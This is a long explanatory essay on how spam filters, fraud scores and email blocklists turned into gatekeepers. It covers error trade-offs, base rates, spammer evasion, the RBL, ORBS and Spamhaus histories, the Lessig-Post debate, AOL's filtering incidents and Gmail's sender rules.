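# How spam filters, content moderation and fraud scores became gatekeepers

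## What an adversarial classifier does, and when it becomes a gatekeeper

A classifier is a program that sorts items into groups. A spam filter sorts email into wanted and unwanted, a bank's fraud system does the same with payments, and a social network's moderation system does it with posts. These are adversarial classifiers because some of the people whose items they sort try to cause mistakes. Spammers reword their messages, and thieves with stolen card numbers imitate the owners' shopping habits. A program that tells cats from dogs has no such opponents.

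Email spam filters were the first of these systems. *Spam and Online Fraud*, a chapter of a textbook on trust and safety (the industry's name for work against online abuse), describes spam as the field's original problem, the first abuse that users could report and the first that engineers fought with machine learning. The chapter puts spam at 45.6% of all email and reports that Facebook removed 730 million pieces of spam in three months of 2024, against 10.5 million pieces of terrorist content. The gap exists because spam makes money. When a form of abuse is profitable, the number of people attempting it grows by orders of magnitude, and no human staff could sort the result by hand.

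Companies and agencies introduced many of these classifiers as routine maintenance. Some later came to determine who could send mail, publish, hold a bank account or draw a benefit. They still make the same kinds of mistakes, but those mistakes now do far more harm.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no. Google's developer tutorial *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes a model that gives each email a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it is spam. The people who run the filter choose a threshold, and messages that score above it go to the spam folder. They can change the threshold at any time without changing the model.

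A system like this can treat a legitimate message, payment or person as bad, which is a false positive, or let a bad one through, which is a false negative. Some legitimate mail looks like spam and vice versa, so the scores of the two groups overlap and no threshold separates them cleanly. Google notes in the same set of tutorials that raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives and increase false negatives. Lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires a model that moves the two groups' scores further apart.

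Each further cut in one type of error also tends to cause a larger rise in the other. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018), which draws on Google's defences against abuse, illustrates this with account recovery, where someone who has lost access to an account must prove ownership to get it back. In its invented figures, cutting the share of rightful owners turned away from 0.3% to 0.2% raises the share of hackers let in from 0.3% to 0.42%. Turning away only 0.1% of owners raises the share of hackers let in to 2%. Operators therefore choose which error they would rather make, based on the harm each does. For account recovery, Bursztein advised turning away more owners. Google leaned the other way with Gmail, where in 2018 it held the rate of good mail in the spam folder to 0.05% and accepted a higher rate, 0.1%, of spam in the inbox.

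### Why most alarms can be wrong

A classifier with low error rates can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. This share of bad items before any sorting is called the base rate. The bank's system catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
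| Honest | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 5,795 alarms, 800 are right, or about 14%. Engineers call this share the precision. For a base rate $b$, a catch rate $d$ and a false positive rate $f$, it comes to

$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.005} \approx 0.14$$

The system classifies 99.5% of payments correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would get 99.9% right, so accuracy is a useless measure here. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, called accuracy misleading for spam filters too, because it counts blocking a legitimate email and letting spam through as equal mistakes.

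Even if the system caught all 1,000 bad payments, precision would rise only to about 17%. For half the alarms to be right at the present catch rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to 0.08%. With the same error rates on a stream of email that is 45.6% spam, the system would flag 364,800 bad messages and 2,720 good ones per million, and more than 99% of its alarms would be right. Precision is higher only because spam is much more common in the email than fraud is among the payments.

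*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through a harsher case. A small computer network writes a million log records a day, and two break-ins leave traces in about twenty of them. Even a detector that never misses a break-in needs a false alarm rate of around one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% are. No one had tested how people monitoring computer security respond to false alarms, but Axelsson cited studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. This bears on the common assurance that a human reviews the machine's decisions. A reviewer going through the bank's 5,795 alarms would see about six honest payments for every fraudulent one, and would soon stop expecting to find fraud.

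How much harm 4,995 false positives do depends on what an alarm triggers. If the flagged items are messages and the alarm moves them to a spam folder, the recipients can look there, and most of them lose a few seconds. Fawcett distinguished between filing legitimate mail in a low-priority folder, which is a tolerable mistake, and deleting it at the server, which leaves no trace of a message whose value only the recipient could judge. If the alarm freezes the account behind a payment, as many as 4,995 honest customers find that their rent does not go out and their card is declined. Even if someone later unfreezes the account, the landlord may already have charged a late fee. The bank could be using the same model at the same threshold as it did when an alarm led to a phone call to the customer.

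### What an opponent changes

So far the example has assumed that fraud doesn't change, and most machine learning makes the same assumption about its data. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how, in spam, fraud and intrusion detection, deploying a classifier causes the data to change in ways that make the classifier ineffective.

Dalvi and colleagues described this as a game. One player picks a classifier. The other, the adversary, can alter its own bad items before submitting them, with a penalty for each feature it alters, and gains if an altered item passes as innocent. The penalties limit how far an item can be disguised, since a spammer won't alter an advertisement so much that it no longer sells the product. Dalvi and colleagues worked out the adversary's best play against naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from each feature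 of an item, such as each word of an email, and compares the total with a threshold. The adversary measures how far its item is above the threshold and finds the changes with the lowest total penalty that would bring it below. It makes those changes only if the penalty is smaller than the gain. A spammer's changes are adding innocent words or breaking up telltale ones.

In their spam experiments, a classifier built to anticipate this play greatly outperformed a standard one. They acknowledged that the result depends on a strong assumption, that each side knows the other's costs and methods. They also studied mainly a single move by each player, whereas real opponents move again. Twenty years later, *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) starts from the same difficulty. The learner moves first, the adversary observes the classifier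 and produces new data, and the classifier then faces a distribution it never trained on.

The share of spam in a user's mail also drifts. Fawcett cited one user whose mail ranged from 32% to 90% spam within a month, which would change any filter's precision even if spammers didn't change their messages.

Retraining a classifier to keep up with its opponents requires fresh examples with correct labels. Opponents hide what they are, which makes the labels unreliable, and users add more unreliable labels when, for example, they report as spam a newsletter they once signed up for. *Spam and Online Fraud* describes how scammers copied photographs of Nelly Agbogu, a Nigerian entrepreneur, to run fake investment accounts. People began reporting her real Instagram account. She reported 50 of the fakes to Facebook, and 28 were still active in June 2020, while her own page went from gaining more than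 10,000 followers a month to barely 500. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reports against her caused the drop.

Blocking biases the labels toward fraud. Chen Zamir, in a podcast for Sardine, a company that sells fraud prevention, pointed out that an approved payment produces feedback, because either the fraud comes to light or the customer returns and behaves normally. A blocked payment produces at best a complaint, which usually stays in a support ticket. A vendor has an interest in saying this, but the reasoning holds regardless. If the operator then trains the next model on its own past blocks, an honest payment that it mistakenly blocked goes into the data as an example of fraud. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues described the upkeep of such systems as repeated rebuilding by hand, and hoped to automate part of it but did not expect anyone to automate all of it.

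### Why operators keep quiet, and who pays for it

To find the easiest disguise, a spammer needs to know which features the classifier looks at, how much each one weighs, and where the threshold lies. An operator who publishes these makes the filter easier to evade. For this reason, Fawcett listed concealment among the possible strategies for people who build filters, along with deception and faster updates. Explaining individual decisions leaks the same information more slowly. If a bank tells a customer "we stopped this because it was over £500 and went to a new payee", thieves can learn from the same explanation to send £499 instead.

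A second reason operators don't explain their decisions is that the classifier doesn't produce an explanation. As Bursztein put it, predicting is not explaining. An operator who wants to explain a score of 0.97 has to build something extra, for example by comparing the blocked item with known attacks or by training separate models for separate kinds of attack. Gmail did some of this, with a banner on each spam message saying in simple terms why it was dangerous. Keeping information from opponents is the more respectable reason for silence, so an operator who hasn't done this work can easily use it as an excuse.

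To contest a decision, an honest person needs to know that it was made, what evidence it rested on and what would count against that evidence. The secrecy that hampers thieves also hides all of this from honest people. A customer who hears only that the bank noticed "unusual activity" cannot know that the problem was a new phone, and so does not think to mention buying one. Secrecy may even burden honest people more, because a spammer can send a thousand variants and see which arrive, while an honest customer has only one account and no wish to run experiments.

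Lageson, in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, studied people with errors in their criminal background checks. Automated matching hid the source data, people struggled to see or challenge what the reports contained, and many of those in the study gave up trying. An operator looking only at complaints would have counted each person who gave up as a correct decision. The same mechanism applies to adversarial classifiers, although background checks are not adversarial classifiers in the strict sense.

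Bursztein recommended human review where the stakes are high and the classifier is unsure, together with an appeal, which lets an affected person have a decision reviewed and reversed. An appeal can work even if the rule is kept secret from the customer, as long as the reviewer can see it and has the authority to override its result.

### Four tests for a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a system that determines whether someone can speak, be heard or get a service, with no practical way around it. Four questions help show whether a classifier has become one.

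1. What does a person lose when the system errs?
2. Can the person go elsewhere?
3. Can anyone override the decision, and in time to matter?
4. Do others act on the output?

For the recipient, a spam folder does well on all four. The recipient loses a little time, can retrieve the message without asking anyone, and can change mail provider, and no other organisation learns that the filter flagged the sender. The sender is in a weaker position, unable to open the recipient's folder and perhaps never finding out that the message went there. So the answers depend on whose position is being assessed, and an operator that consults only its own users will get them wrong.

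A frozen bank account is a serious loss to the customer. The answers to the other questions depend on arrangements outside the model. If the customer has a second account and a clerk can lift the freeze the same day, the error is an expensive nuisance. If the bank passes its suspicion to other banks and they refuse the customer too, the customer can no longer go elsewhere, and a clerk at the first bank can't undo the harm alone. The last of the four questions, whether others act on the decision, is the easiest for an operator to overlook because it happens in other organizations. In Lageson's case, employers and landlords used the records to judge who was fit for a job or a flat.

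A classifier can therefore move from one set of answers to another while its code stays the same, and the usual name for that sort of movement is function creep. Scholars used the term so freely, Koops remarked, that they rarely stopped to define it; most meant something like the gradual expansion of a system beyond its original purpose. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, supplied a definition: "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The weight falls on "transformative". A spam filter that handles ten times as much mail as before has grown, and its proper activity, what it is there to do, is what it always was. A filter that used to move mail to a folder and now deletes it does something different in kind, even if the change took one line in a settings file. It is contestable because people would have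 had reason to object, and the smallness of each step meant that nobody raised the question. (Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that such systems are built for repurposing, so that creep is their normal way of working.)

Suppose a bank first uses a fraud score to pick which payments staff should check. Later, to save time overnight, it lets the system block the highest-scoring payments automatically. A year on, it starts sending its list of blocked customers to a shared database. Each step seems like a modest extension of the one before, but after the third, a score once used to pick payments for review can keep a person from opening an account anywhere. Other classifiers are gatekeepers from the start, as when an agency openly installs one to stop benefit payments. The question then is whether anyone worked out beforehand how many of its alarms would be right.

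## Email blocklists and spam filters, 1997 to 2006

In 1997 two internet engineers, Paul Vixie and Dave Rand, started keeping a list of network addresses that had sent them spam. Vixie's particular target was Cyber Promotions, a bulk mailer that relayed its messages through other people's mail servers to get around blocks on its own. He refused the traffic on his own machines, and other network managers copied him. The list became the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL), and the body that ran it became the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS).

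A blocklist is cruder than a filter that scores each message. An address is either listed or not, and a listing affects innocent people who share the address as much as it affects the spammer.

### From listing to refused mail

At first Vixie and Rand distributed the list to routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. A router that used the list blocked all traffic with a listed network, web pages as well as mail. Vixie (2008), in *History Question*, recalled that Eric Ziegast, who worked for him, disliked this. In October 1997 Ziegast copied the list into the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory computers use to turn names into addresses, and wrote a four-line rule that let a mail server look up senders there. Subscribers could now refuse a network's mail without blocking its other traffic. The DNS version soon became more popular than the router version.

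*DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) describes how a mail server checks a blocklist. When the server receives a connection from 192.0.2.99, for example, it reverses the four numbers, adds the name of the blocklist, and looks up 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com in the Domain Name System (DNS). If the address is not on the list, the lookup finds no entry and the server accepts the connection. If the address is listed, the lookup returns a dummy address, usually 127.0.0.2, and often a line of text with the reason for the listing. The server then refuses the connection without notifying the recipient, though the sender may see that line of text in an error message.

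A network could get onto the RBL without sending any spam. According to *What Larry Doesn't Get* (Post, 2000), MAPS also listed networks that hosted the web pages spammers advertised, and those that ran an "open relay", a mail server that forwards messages for strangers. Subscribers could delete mail both to and from listed networks. Post, who taught law at Temple University, gave the example of a friend whose internet service provider (ISP) was on the list. If Temple subscribed, their messages to each other would vanish.

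Earlier filters gave recipients more control. In early 1997 AOL, then the largest American internet provider, had a filter named PreferredMail. A book chapter from O'Reilly says users could turn it on themselves, and that it blocked mail from a list of domains AOL had chosen. When a mail server checks a blocklist at the moment of connection, the recipient never sees the blocked mail and usually cannot turn the check off.

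Network operators had good reasons to want to decide which mail to block. Wagner (2002), in *ORBZ Demise Resurrects Spam Debate*, quoted a network administrator in Kentucky whose company had found that junk made up almost 62% of its mail and took 30 to 40 hours of staff time a week. When the ORBZ blocklist shut down in March 2002, a provider in Texas received so much spam that it had to keep restarting its mail server. Filters on customers' computers would not have helped either company, because they act only after a message has used the operator's bandwidth. A federal court in Ohio had also supported the operators' position in February 1997, when it treated Cyber Promotions' use of another company's mail servers as a form of trespass.

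Wagner also found operators who disagreed. William Walsh, who ran a hosting company in California, thought that customers should decide what mail they received and that providers should give them the tools to do so. Sheldon Koehler, who owned a small provider in Washington state, answered that filtering was one of the most common reasons people signed up with him.

MAPS maintained that only its subscribers blocked mail. A former employee, writing on the blog Spam Resource in August 2001, made the same defence but conceded that subscribers often took MAPS's advice without reviewing individual listings. MAPS openly warned, in a statement quoted by a column in the trade publication Datamation, that the list was unsuitable for anyone unwilling "to occasionally throw out a baby with the bathwater". The customers whose mail went missing generally did not see the warning that network managers read,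 and might never learn that anyone had written to them.

Subscribers could also forget that they had subscribed. Vixie noted in 2008 that mail servers were still querying the original 1997 name. Levine warned that some operators, when they closed a blocklist, had set it to list every internet address, so any server still using it would reject all its mail.

### How MIT got past ORBS

A mail server that could query one list could easily query another. The Open Relay Behavior Modification System (ORBS), a competitor to the RBL, searched for open relays and listed them automatically, without notice. Vixie discussed both lists with a Harvard class on internet law in 1999, and the student notes, the Berkman Center's *IS99 Class 10*, give a good account of what it was like to be listed.

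MIT's network manager, identified in the notes only as Jeff, told the class that ORBS kept blocking the university. He couldn't prevent this because the campus had too many computers for him to be sure that none was an open relay. MIT had ended up on a part of the list that took more pleading to get off. But some companies that used ORBS exempted MIT and still blocked everyone else on the list, and others dropped ORBS altogether when they found MIT on it.

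The phrase for this in the notes is "Justice for the Mighty." The companies corrected the false positive with an exemption for MIT alone, which also removed the complaint that might have led them to ask how many other legitimate senders ORBS was blocking. A small college with the same stray relay would have stayed blocked, and its complaints would have carried less weight.

The RBL had also blocked MIT. Jeff and Vixie disagreed about how much notice MAPS had given, and Jeff thought MAPS's test for open relays was unreliable because it sent only a couple of messages. MAPS eventually took MIT off the list. Vixie cited the removal as evidence that a list run by people could make sensible exceptions.

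Some list operators blocked innocent senders on purpose. The Datamation column reproduced a newsgroup exchange about another list, SPEWS, in which a company that didn't send spam asked how to get off the list. It had bought its addresses from the telecoms firm Sprint, and they were next to those of a customer SPEWS objected to. The reply was that SPEWS had listed Sprint, not the company, and that the company could accept the blocking, persuade Sprint to throw out its spammers, or send its mail through someone else's server. Such blocking was meant to make customers put pressure on their provider or leave, which assumed that they could find another provider.

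### Lessig against Post

Lawrence Lessig, then a Harvard law professor, objected to all this in *The Spam Wars* (1998), an Industry Standard column about the coming fight between "spam vigilantes" and the providers who resisted them. He complained that private volunteers were settling fundamental questions about how the network would work, and that people who disagreed had no forum where they could say so without punishment. He thought it obvious that policy should not be made this way, but admitted that he didn't know what could replace it.

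Post found the word "obvious" puzzling and asked why the vigilantes shouldn't be called activists. He agreed with the central claim of Lessig's 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, that the design of software regulates behaviour much as law does and carries values with it, but he rejected two further steps in the argument. Lessig assumed that commerce would leave a few large companies in control. Post replied that markets are good at producing variety, so people who dislike one design can choose another. Lessig also held that choosing between values is political and should be done collectively. Post answered that the English language shapes social life as deeply as any software, yet it changes through countless individual decisions and nobody wants the government to plan it.

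Post saw the RBL as a proposal that each network could accept or ignore. He told the Harvard class that it amounted to shunning, which was milder than law. A law would have to define spam and could then seize a spammer's property or send him to jail. Jeff replied that providers subscribed to the list and imposed it on their customers. Anyone in Cambridge who wanted broadband had to buy it from MediaOne, so if MediaOne subscribed, they had no choice. Jonathan Zittrain, who was teaching the class and speaking for the absent Lessig, doubted that customers knew enough about blocklists to choose a provider based on them. Post replied that voters are badly informed too.

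Lessig's later work exposes a weakness in Post's comparison with language. People who dislike a new word can go on speaking without it and still be understood, but email senders have less freedom. Lessig (2006), in *code v2*, pointed out that if 5 out of every 100 recipients cannot get a company's mail because of how its server is set up, the company will change the set-up, however sensible it was. A small minority of networks can therefore set the rules for senders who never subscribed to a blocklist. MAPS had already used this leverage on large companies, and according to the class notes it had threatened to list Amazon for doing too little to stop bulk messages going out through its site.

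Lessig's criticism about appeals was also well founded. Anyone could check whether a particular address was on the RBL, and why, but seeing the whole list required signing a non-disclosure agreement. SPEWS took no appeals. In eWeek's *A Bounty on Spammers* (2002), Lessig quoted its published answer to how one could contact it: "One does not." He proposed a law that would require a label on unsolicited advertising and pay $10,000 to the first person who proved a violation. He wanted a person rather than a machine to decide whether someone had broken the rules.

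When Vixie was asked in class what he would think of the project if it were someone else's, he said it sounded pretty bad, since one man could block a massive part of the net without accountability. He continued because he did not expect Congress to act. At the end of the class, most of the law students said private boycott lists were not accountable enough. Zittrain agreed, but said he was happy to have the filtering.

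### Suing a blocklist

Vixie had expected a lawsuit soon after he started, and he hoped a court would settle the questions Congress was avoiding, but nobody had sued him by 1999. The best-known case came later, against the Spamhaus Project, a non-profit blocklist that Steve Linford had founded in London in 1998. David Linhardt ran e360 Insight, a Chicago email marketing company whose addresses Spamhaus had repeatedly listed. In 2006 he sued Spamhaus for defamation and for interference with his contracts and business prospects.

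The case settled very little because the judge ruled by default. According to CircleID, Spamhaus's lawyers withdrew in the middle of a hearing, leaving no one to oppose the judgment. The later district court opinion, *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, shows that the $11,715,000 in damages came from Linhardt's unchallenged estimates of $9,250,000 for customers he might have won and $2,465,000 for other losses. In 2007 the appeals court let the finding of liability stand but threw out the award.

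After both sides argued the damages, e360's award against Spamhaus fell from about $11 million to $27,002. One of e360's exhibits had put its losses at $122,271,346, and in closing argument it asked for $30 million, according to *Judge Kocoras Cuts Down $11MM Award Against Spamhaus to $27,000* on Eric Goldman's blog. Linhardt's companies had together made $332,000 in profit over five years, according to Pinsent Masons' *11m spamhaus damages award reduced to 27000*. The judge accepted that the listing had ended e360's contracts with three customers and awarded one month's income from them, $27,000, plus a dollar on each of the other two claims. In *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011), the Seventh Circuit cut the total to three dollars.

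Spamhaus was held liable by default, so no court decided whether it had been right to list e360. It also lost the chance to argue a plausible defence, the legal immunity that American law gives to filtering. e360 was awarded three dollars after five years of litigation, and the case gave legitimate senders little guidance on whether they could successfully challenge a blocklist.

### Filters that count words

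Spammers can move to a new address faster than volunteers can list it. In his 2002 essay "A Plan for Spam", the programmer Paul Graham argued that spammers' weak point is the message, which is harder to change because it has to persuade the reader to do something. In his 2013 history *Spam*, Brunton calls the essay one of the most influential documents in the fight against email spam.

Graham's method was naive Bayes, the adding up of evidence word by word that the last section described. The user sorts some mail into good and bad, and the program counts how often each word turns up in each pile. Suppose a word occurs in 5% of spam messages and 0.1% of good ones. It is 50 times as common in spam, so its ratio is 50. Words that are commoner in good mail have ratios below 1. To judge a new message, the program starts with the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by the ratio of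 each word:

$$\text{odds of spam} = \text{prior odds} \times r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n$$

The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another, which they are not. It works surprisingly well regardless.

If a little under half of all mail is spam, the prior odds that a message is spam are about even. Suppose an advertisement contains two telltale words, one 50 times as common in spam as in good mail and the other 4 times as common. Together they raise the odds to 200 to 1. The spammer then pads the message with ordinary words, each five times as common in good mail as in spam, so each word multiplies the odds by 0.2.

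| Words counted so far | Odds of spam | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two telltale words (50 and 4) | 200 to 1 | 99.5% |
| plus one innocent word | 40 to 1 | 97.6% |
| plus two | 8 to 1 | 88.9% |
| plus three | 1.6 to 1 | 61.5% |
| plus four | 0.32 to 1 | 24.2% |

Four harmless words have turned a near-certain spam into a message that is probably legitimate, and the sales pitch is still all there.

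In the example from Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer could also misspell the word with the ratio of 50, so that the filter no longer recognises that word. That leaves odds of 4 to 1, and adding one innocent word brings them down to 0.8 to 1. This takes two changes, compared with four for padding alone, but a garbled sales pitch may lose buyers, while extra words at the foot of a message do almost no harm. The filter's designer can make the same calculation in advance, and treat a message as suspect if a few changes that do little harm to the pitch could have produced it from an obvious advertisement.

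Bayesian mail filtering predates 2002. Jason Rennie's program ifile had sorted mail this way since 1996, and in 1998 several groups, among them Mehran Sahami and colleagues, published Bayesian filters for junk mail. Brunton attributes their small impact to false positives. An earlier system by Pantel and Lin misjudged 1.16% of good mail, while Graham reported 0.03% on his own. For someone who receives 10,000 legitimate messages, that is 116 lost messages compared with 3. Graham's figure comes from one programmer's inbox, so it is weak evidence about anybody else's. Still, a spam message that gets through takes up about four seconds of a reader's time, while losing a job offer can do far more harm, so people would not use a filter that lost one good message in a hundred.

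Graham lowered his false positive rate partly by counting every word in good mail twice. This halves all the ratios, which protects legitimate messages but also helps spammers. In the example, the advertisement would start at 50 to 1, each innocent word would have a ratio of 0.1, and two such words would get it through the filter.

He also let the filter keep learning, whereas some earlier designers had built in fixed clues. One group assumed that junk mail rarely had attachments, usually arrived at night and almost never came from university addresses. Within a few years, spammers had made these assumptions wrong. A rule in the popular filter SpamAssassin treated any message dated 2010 as suspicious, because 2010 was far in the future when the rule was written. When 2010 arrived, the rule counted against ordinary mail.

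Graham wanted people to train their own filters, since no definition of spam fits everyone. Brunton illustrates this with emails that American regulators released in 2003 from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Researchers who sorted them into spam and good mail marked many stock tips, sports betting announcements and religious mailings as spam, but later suspected they had been wrong. Colleagues at the Texan energy trader ordinarily sent each other such messages. Yet large mail services, including AOL and Microsoft, soon adopted Bayesian filters, some of which judged mail for everyone on the service. These shared filters were easier to attack than personal ones, because a spammer could open an account with the provider and test messages on it, but couldn't see which words a stranger's correspondents used.

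### What AOL refused

On 14 December 2001, Harvard sent early admission decisions by email for the first time. The anthrax letters that autumn had made the mail unreliable, and more than 90% of the 6,126 applicants asked for an email as well as a letter. AOL returned between 75 and 100 of the messages. An Associated Press story published by News On 6, *AOL glitch blocks Harvard admissions office's e-mails to dozens of prospective students* (2002), reported that AOL's servers had classified them as spam and that AOL could not explain why.

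An AOL spokesman said that filtering had "absolutely not" caused the returns of Harvard's email, according to Mosteller's article *Record Early Action Pool Receives Decisions* in Harvard's student newspaper. He said that about 75 of some 2,000 messages had bounced, and that full mailboxes or mistyped addresses could account for that. A failure rate under 4% is believable for addresses that teenagers had typed into a form. But the same spokesman told the Associated Press that it was "hard to say" what would have made the system filter Harvard's mail, which sounds like an admission that it had. The error messages would have settled the matter, but neither article quotes one.

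The undelivered emails did little harm. Harvard knew from the bounces which ones had failed, most of the students telephoned the admissions office, and paper letters were on the way.

*AOL Decides Emergency Alert Messages Are Spam*, a 2005 Techdirt blog post, relayed a report that a local government in Florida had been sending hurricane and tornado warnings that apparently reached no AOL users. People expecting an admissions decision notice when it fails to arrive, but nobody notices a missing tornado warning, because on most days there is none to send. Techdirt complained that recipients could not see what AOL had blocked and that senders had no way to protest. A commenter disagreed, saying that AOL ran a free whitelist of approved senders and was quick to unblock servers that served the public interest if their owners explained politely. The story is second-hand and the comment is one person's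 experience, but the two are compatible, because a whitelist helps senders who know that something has gone wrong.

### Paying to get through

Because spam filters could stop legitimate mail, companies began selling senders ways around them. An essay that circulated on the Interesting People mailing list in April 2003 described a new company, Habeas, which sold a trademarked phrase that legitimate senders could put in their messages to get past the filters. In early 2006, AOL planned to adopt a larger service, Goodmail's CertifiedEmail, which would let bulk senders pay to have their mail skip the filters.

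The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined the campaign group MoveOn, the trade union federation AFL-CIO, Gun Owners of America and many others in a coalition against AOL's plan to let senders pay to avoid its spam filters. The coalition, which had a website at DearAOL.com, mainly argued that AOL would have less reason to fix the filters' mistakes if it earned money from senders trying to avoid them, and that charities and small groups that couldn't pay would have to put up with the errors.

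In April 2006, AOL began refusing every message that contained a link to the campaign's site. More than 100 people who had signed the petition received permanent failure notices when they tried to tell friends about it. Wes Boyd, a founder of MoveOn, sent his brother-in-law one message with the link, which bounced, and another without it, which went through. AOL called the fault a glitch. According to EFF, the company said such problems usually take three to five working days to fix, but it fixed this one about twenty minutes after the coalition's press release went out.

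The coalition called AOL's blocking of its link censorship, but its evidence doesn't show intent. More than 350,000 people had signed the campaign's letters, and if many of them sent friends the same link within a few weeks, the traffic would have looked much like a spam run. An automatic rule could have blocked it without anyone at AOL reading the messages. EFF made a better point when it asked how long a small organisation with no reporters to call would have waited. MIT had been in the same position with ORBS, and had got an exemption because it was a prominent institution.

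Critics thought the campaign exaggerated, since no one had to buy CertifiedEmail and AOL already had a free whitelist. Payment is also useful evidence that a message isn't spam, because a spammer who sends millions of messages for tiny returns can't afford the fee. Esther Dyson, a technology investor, agreed to argue for sender fees against EFF at a public debate that April, and Bill Gates had proposed a kind of email postage in 2004. Even Lessig, in *code v2*, imagined senders attaching a penny to each advertisement. In his scheme, however, the penny went to the recipient, who chose whether to accept such mail. With Goodmail, the money went to the companies that ran the system, and AOL chose which mail to accept.

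### Whether anyone still had a choice

Post had told the Harvard class that a single list would worry him more than several. He said it would really bother him if Microsoft built a blocklist into its software, and he might have to reconsider his position if most of the country had only one or two internet providers. Vixie, on the same panel, expected the lists to consolidate and was trying to bring others under MAPS.

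Post was mostly right about the lists themselves. MAPS began asking subscribers to sign a contract or pay in 2001, and the former employee at Spam Resource expected this to reduce MAPS's influence. ORBS broke up after a court case in New Zealand, and three successors took its place. When one of them, ORBZ, closed in 2002, the Texan provider with the overloaded mail server moved to Spamhaus the next day. Network operators could choose between lists and switch easily. Even so, by 2006 the lists of a single organisation, Spamhaus, protected some 650 million email users.

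By AOL's own figure of 2,000 messages, about a third of Harvard's emailed applicants used AOL, at a time when several thousand providers were supposedly competing for them. A provider that large could impose its rules on senders by itself, so Lessig's boycott could work without any blocklist winning the market. AOL's filter was also harder to examine than the RBL, where anyone could look up an address and find a reason. Ferrara (2019) suspects in *The History of Digital Spam* that much of the best work on spam detection is now secret, because companies such as Google and Microsoft want to protect their investment and keep spammers from learning their methods. Ferrara also describes the filters as close to perfect, so people with mailboxes at these companies have probably gained from the change.

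Lessig's alternative fared no better. By 2003, 36 American states had passed their own spam laws, and California and Delaware required senders to get permission first. Congress then passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrode most of these laws, according to *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* in Issues in Science and Technology. The act let advertisers send unsolicited mail until the recipient opted out, and it did not let individuals sue over spam they received. One filtering company reported that 97% of spam in 2004 broke the new law. Libertarians concluded that collective decisions are worse than Lessig supposed, and a contributor to Cato Unbound wrote that the act had legalised junk email. *Spam Policy* instead blames lawmakers for treating spam as ordinary commerce. The companies that ran the mailboxes still decided which mail to let through.

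Post's defence also left out the sender. Someone who disliked AOL's filter could open a Hotmail account, as the Harvard class noted in 1999, and keep the same internet connection. But Harvard's admissions office could not switch its applicants to another email provider, and the county in Florida had to send its storm warnings to the addresses its residents had given.

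## Gmail's spam filter and political fundraising mail, 2020 to 2026

Like the Florida county sending storm warnings, a political campaign that raises money by email has to write to people at whichever provider they use, and in the United States that is most often Gmail. Reaching the inbox instead of the spam folder can be worth millions of dollars to a campaign over time, according to *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails*, an August 2026 New York Times story in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

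Since 2020, Republicans have complained that Gmail sends their fundraising emails to spam while delivering those of Democrats. Researchers have measured a wide gap between the parties, but its cause is harder to establish. The filter could be biased against Republicans, or it could be reacting to how their committees send mail.

### How Gmail judges a sender

Graham's filter mainly weighed the words of a message. Gmail also weighs the sender's record, so it has to know who the sender is. Because anyone can type anything in the "From" line, providers rely on three checks. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sender adds a cryptographic signature, and the receiving server checks it against a key that the domain publishes. The third check, DMARC, requires at least one of the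 other two to match the domain in the "From" line that the reader sees, and the domain's owner publishes an instruction for mail that fails. CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* (2026) explains that one check is not enough because forwarding a message can break SPF, and a server along the way can alter the part that DKIM signed.

Since February 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have required everyone who sends mail to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF or DKIM. Bulk senders need both, plus DMARC, and their marketing mail needs a one-click way to unsubscribe. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to such accounts in a day. Google counts all of a domain's subdomains together, and a domain that reaches the threshold once is permanently considered a bulk sender. In November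 2025, Google began to step up enforcement, with temporary and permanent rejections of mail that breaks the rules.

A sender can pass all these checks and still send unwanted mail, so Google also tracks the spam rate, the share of a sender's messages that recipients report as spam. Google tells senders to stay below 0.1% and never to reach 0.3%, which is 300 complaints per 100,000 messages. Delivery starts to suffer above 0.1%. According to CaptainDNS, the rate counts only messages that carry a DKIM signature and reach the inboxes of engaged users. People don't report mail they haven't seen, so a sender can have a low rate because Gmail has already kept most of its mail out of inboxes.

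Another kind of evidence comes from spam traps, which are addresses that anti-spam organisations set up to catch unsolicited mail and that are never used to sign up for anything. Mail to a trap suggests that the sender scraped addresses from websites, bought a list or failed to clean an old one. Repeatedly mailing traps ruins a domain's reputation and tends to put the domain on the blocklists that anti-abuse organisations share (Krebs on Security, 2025).

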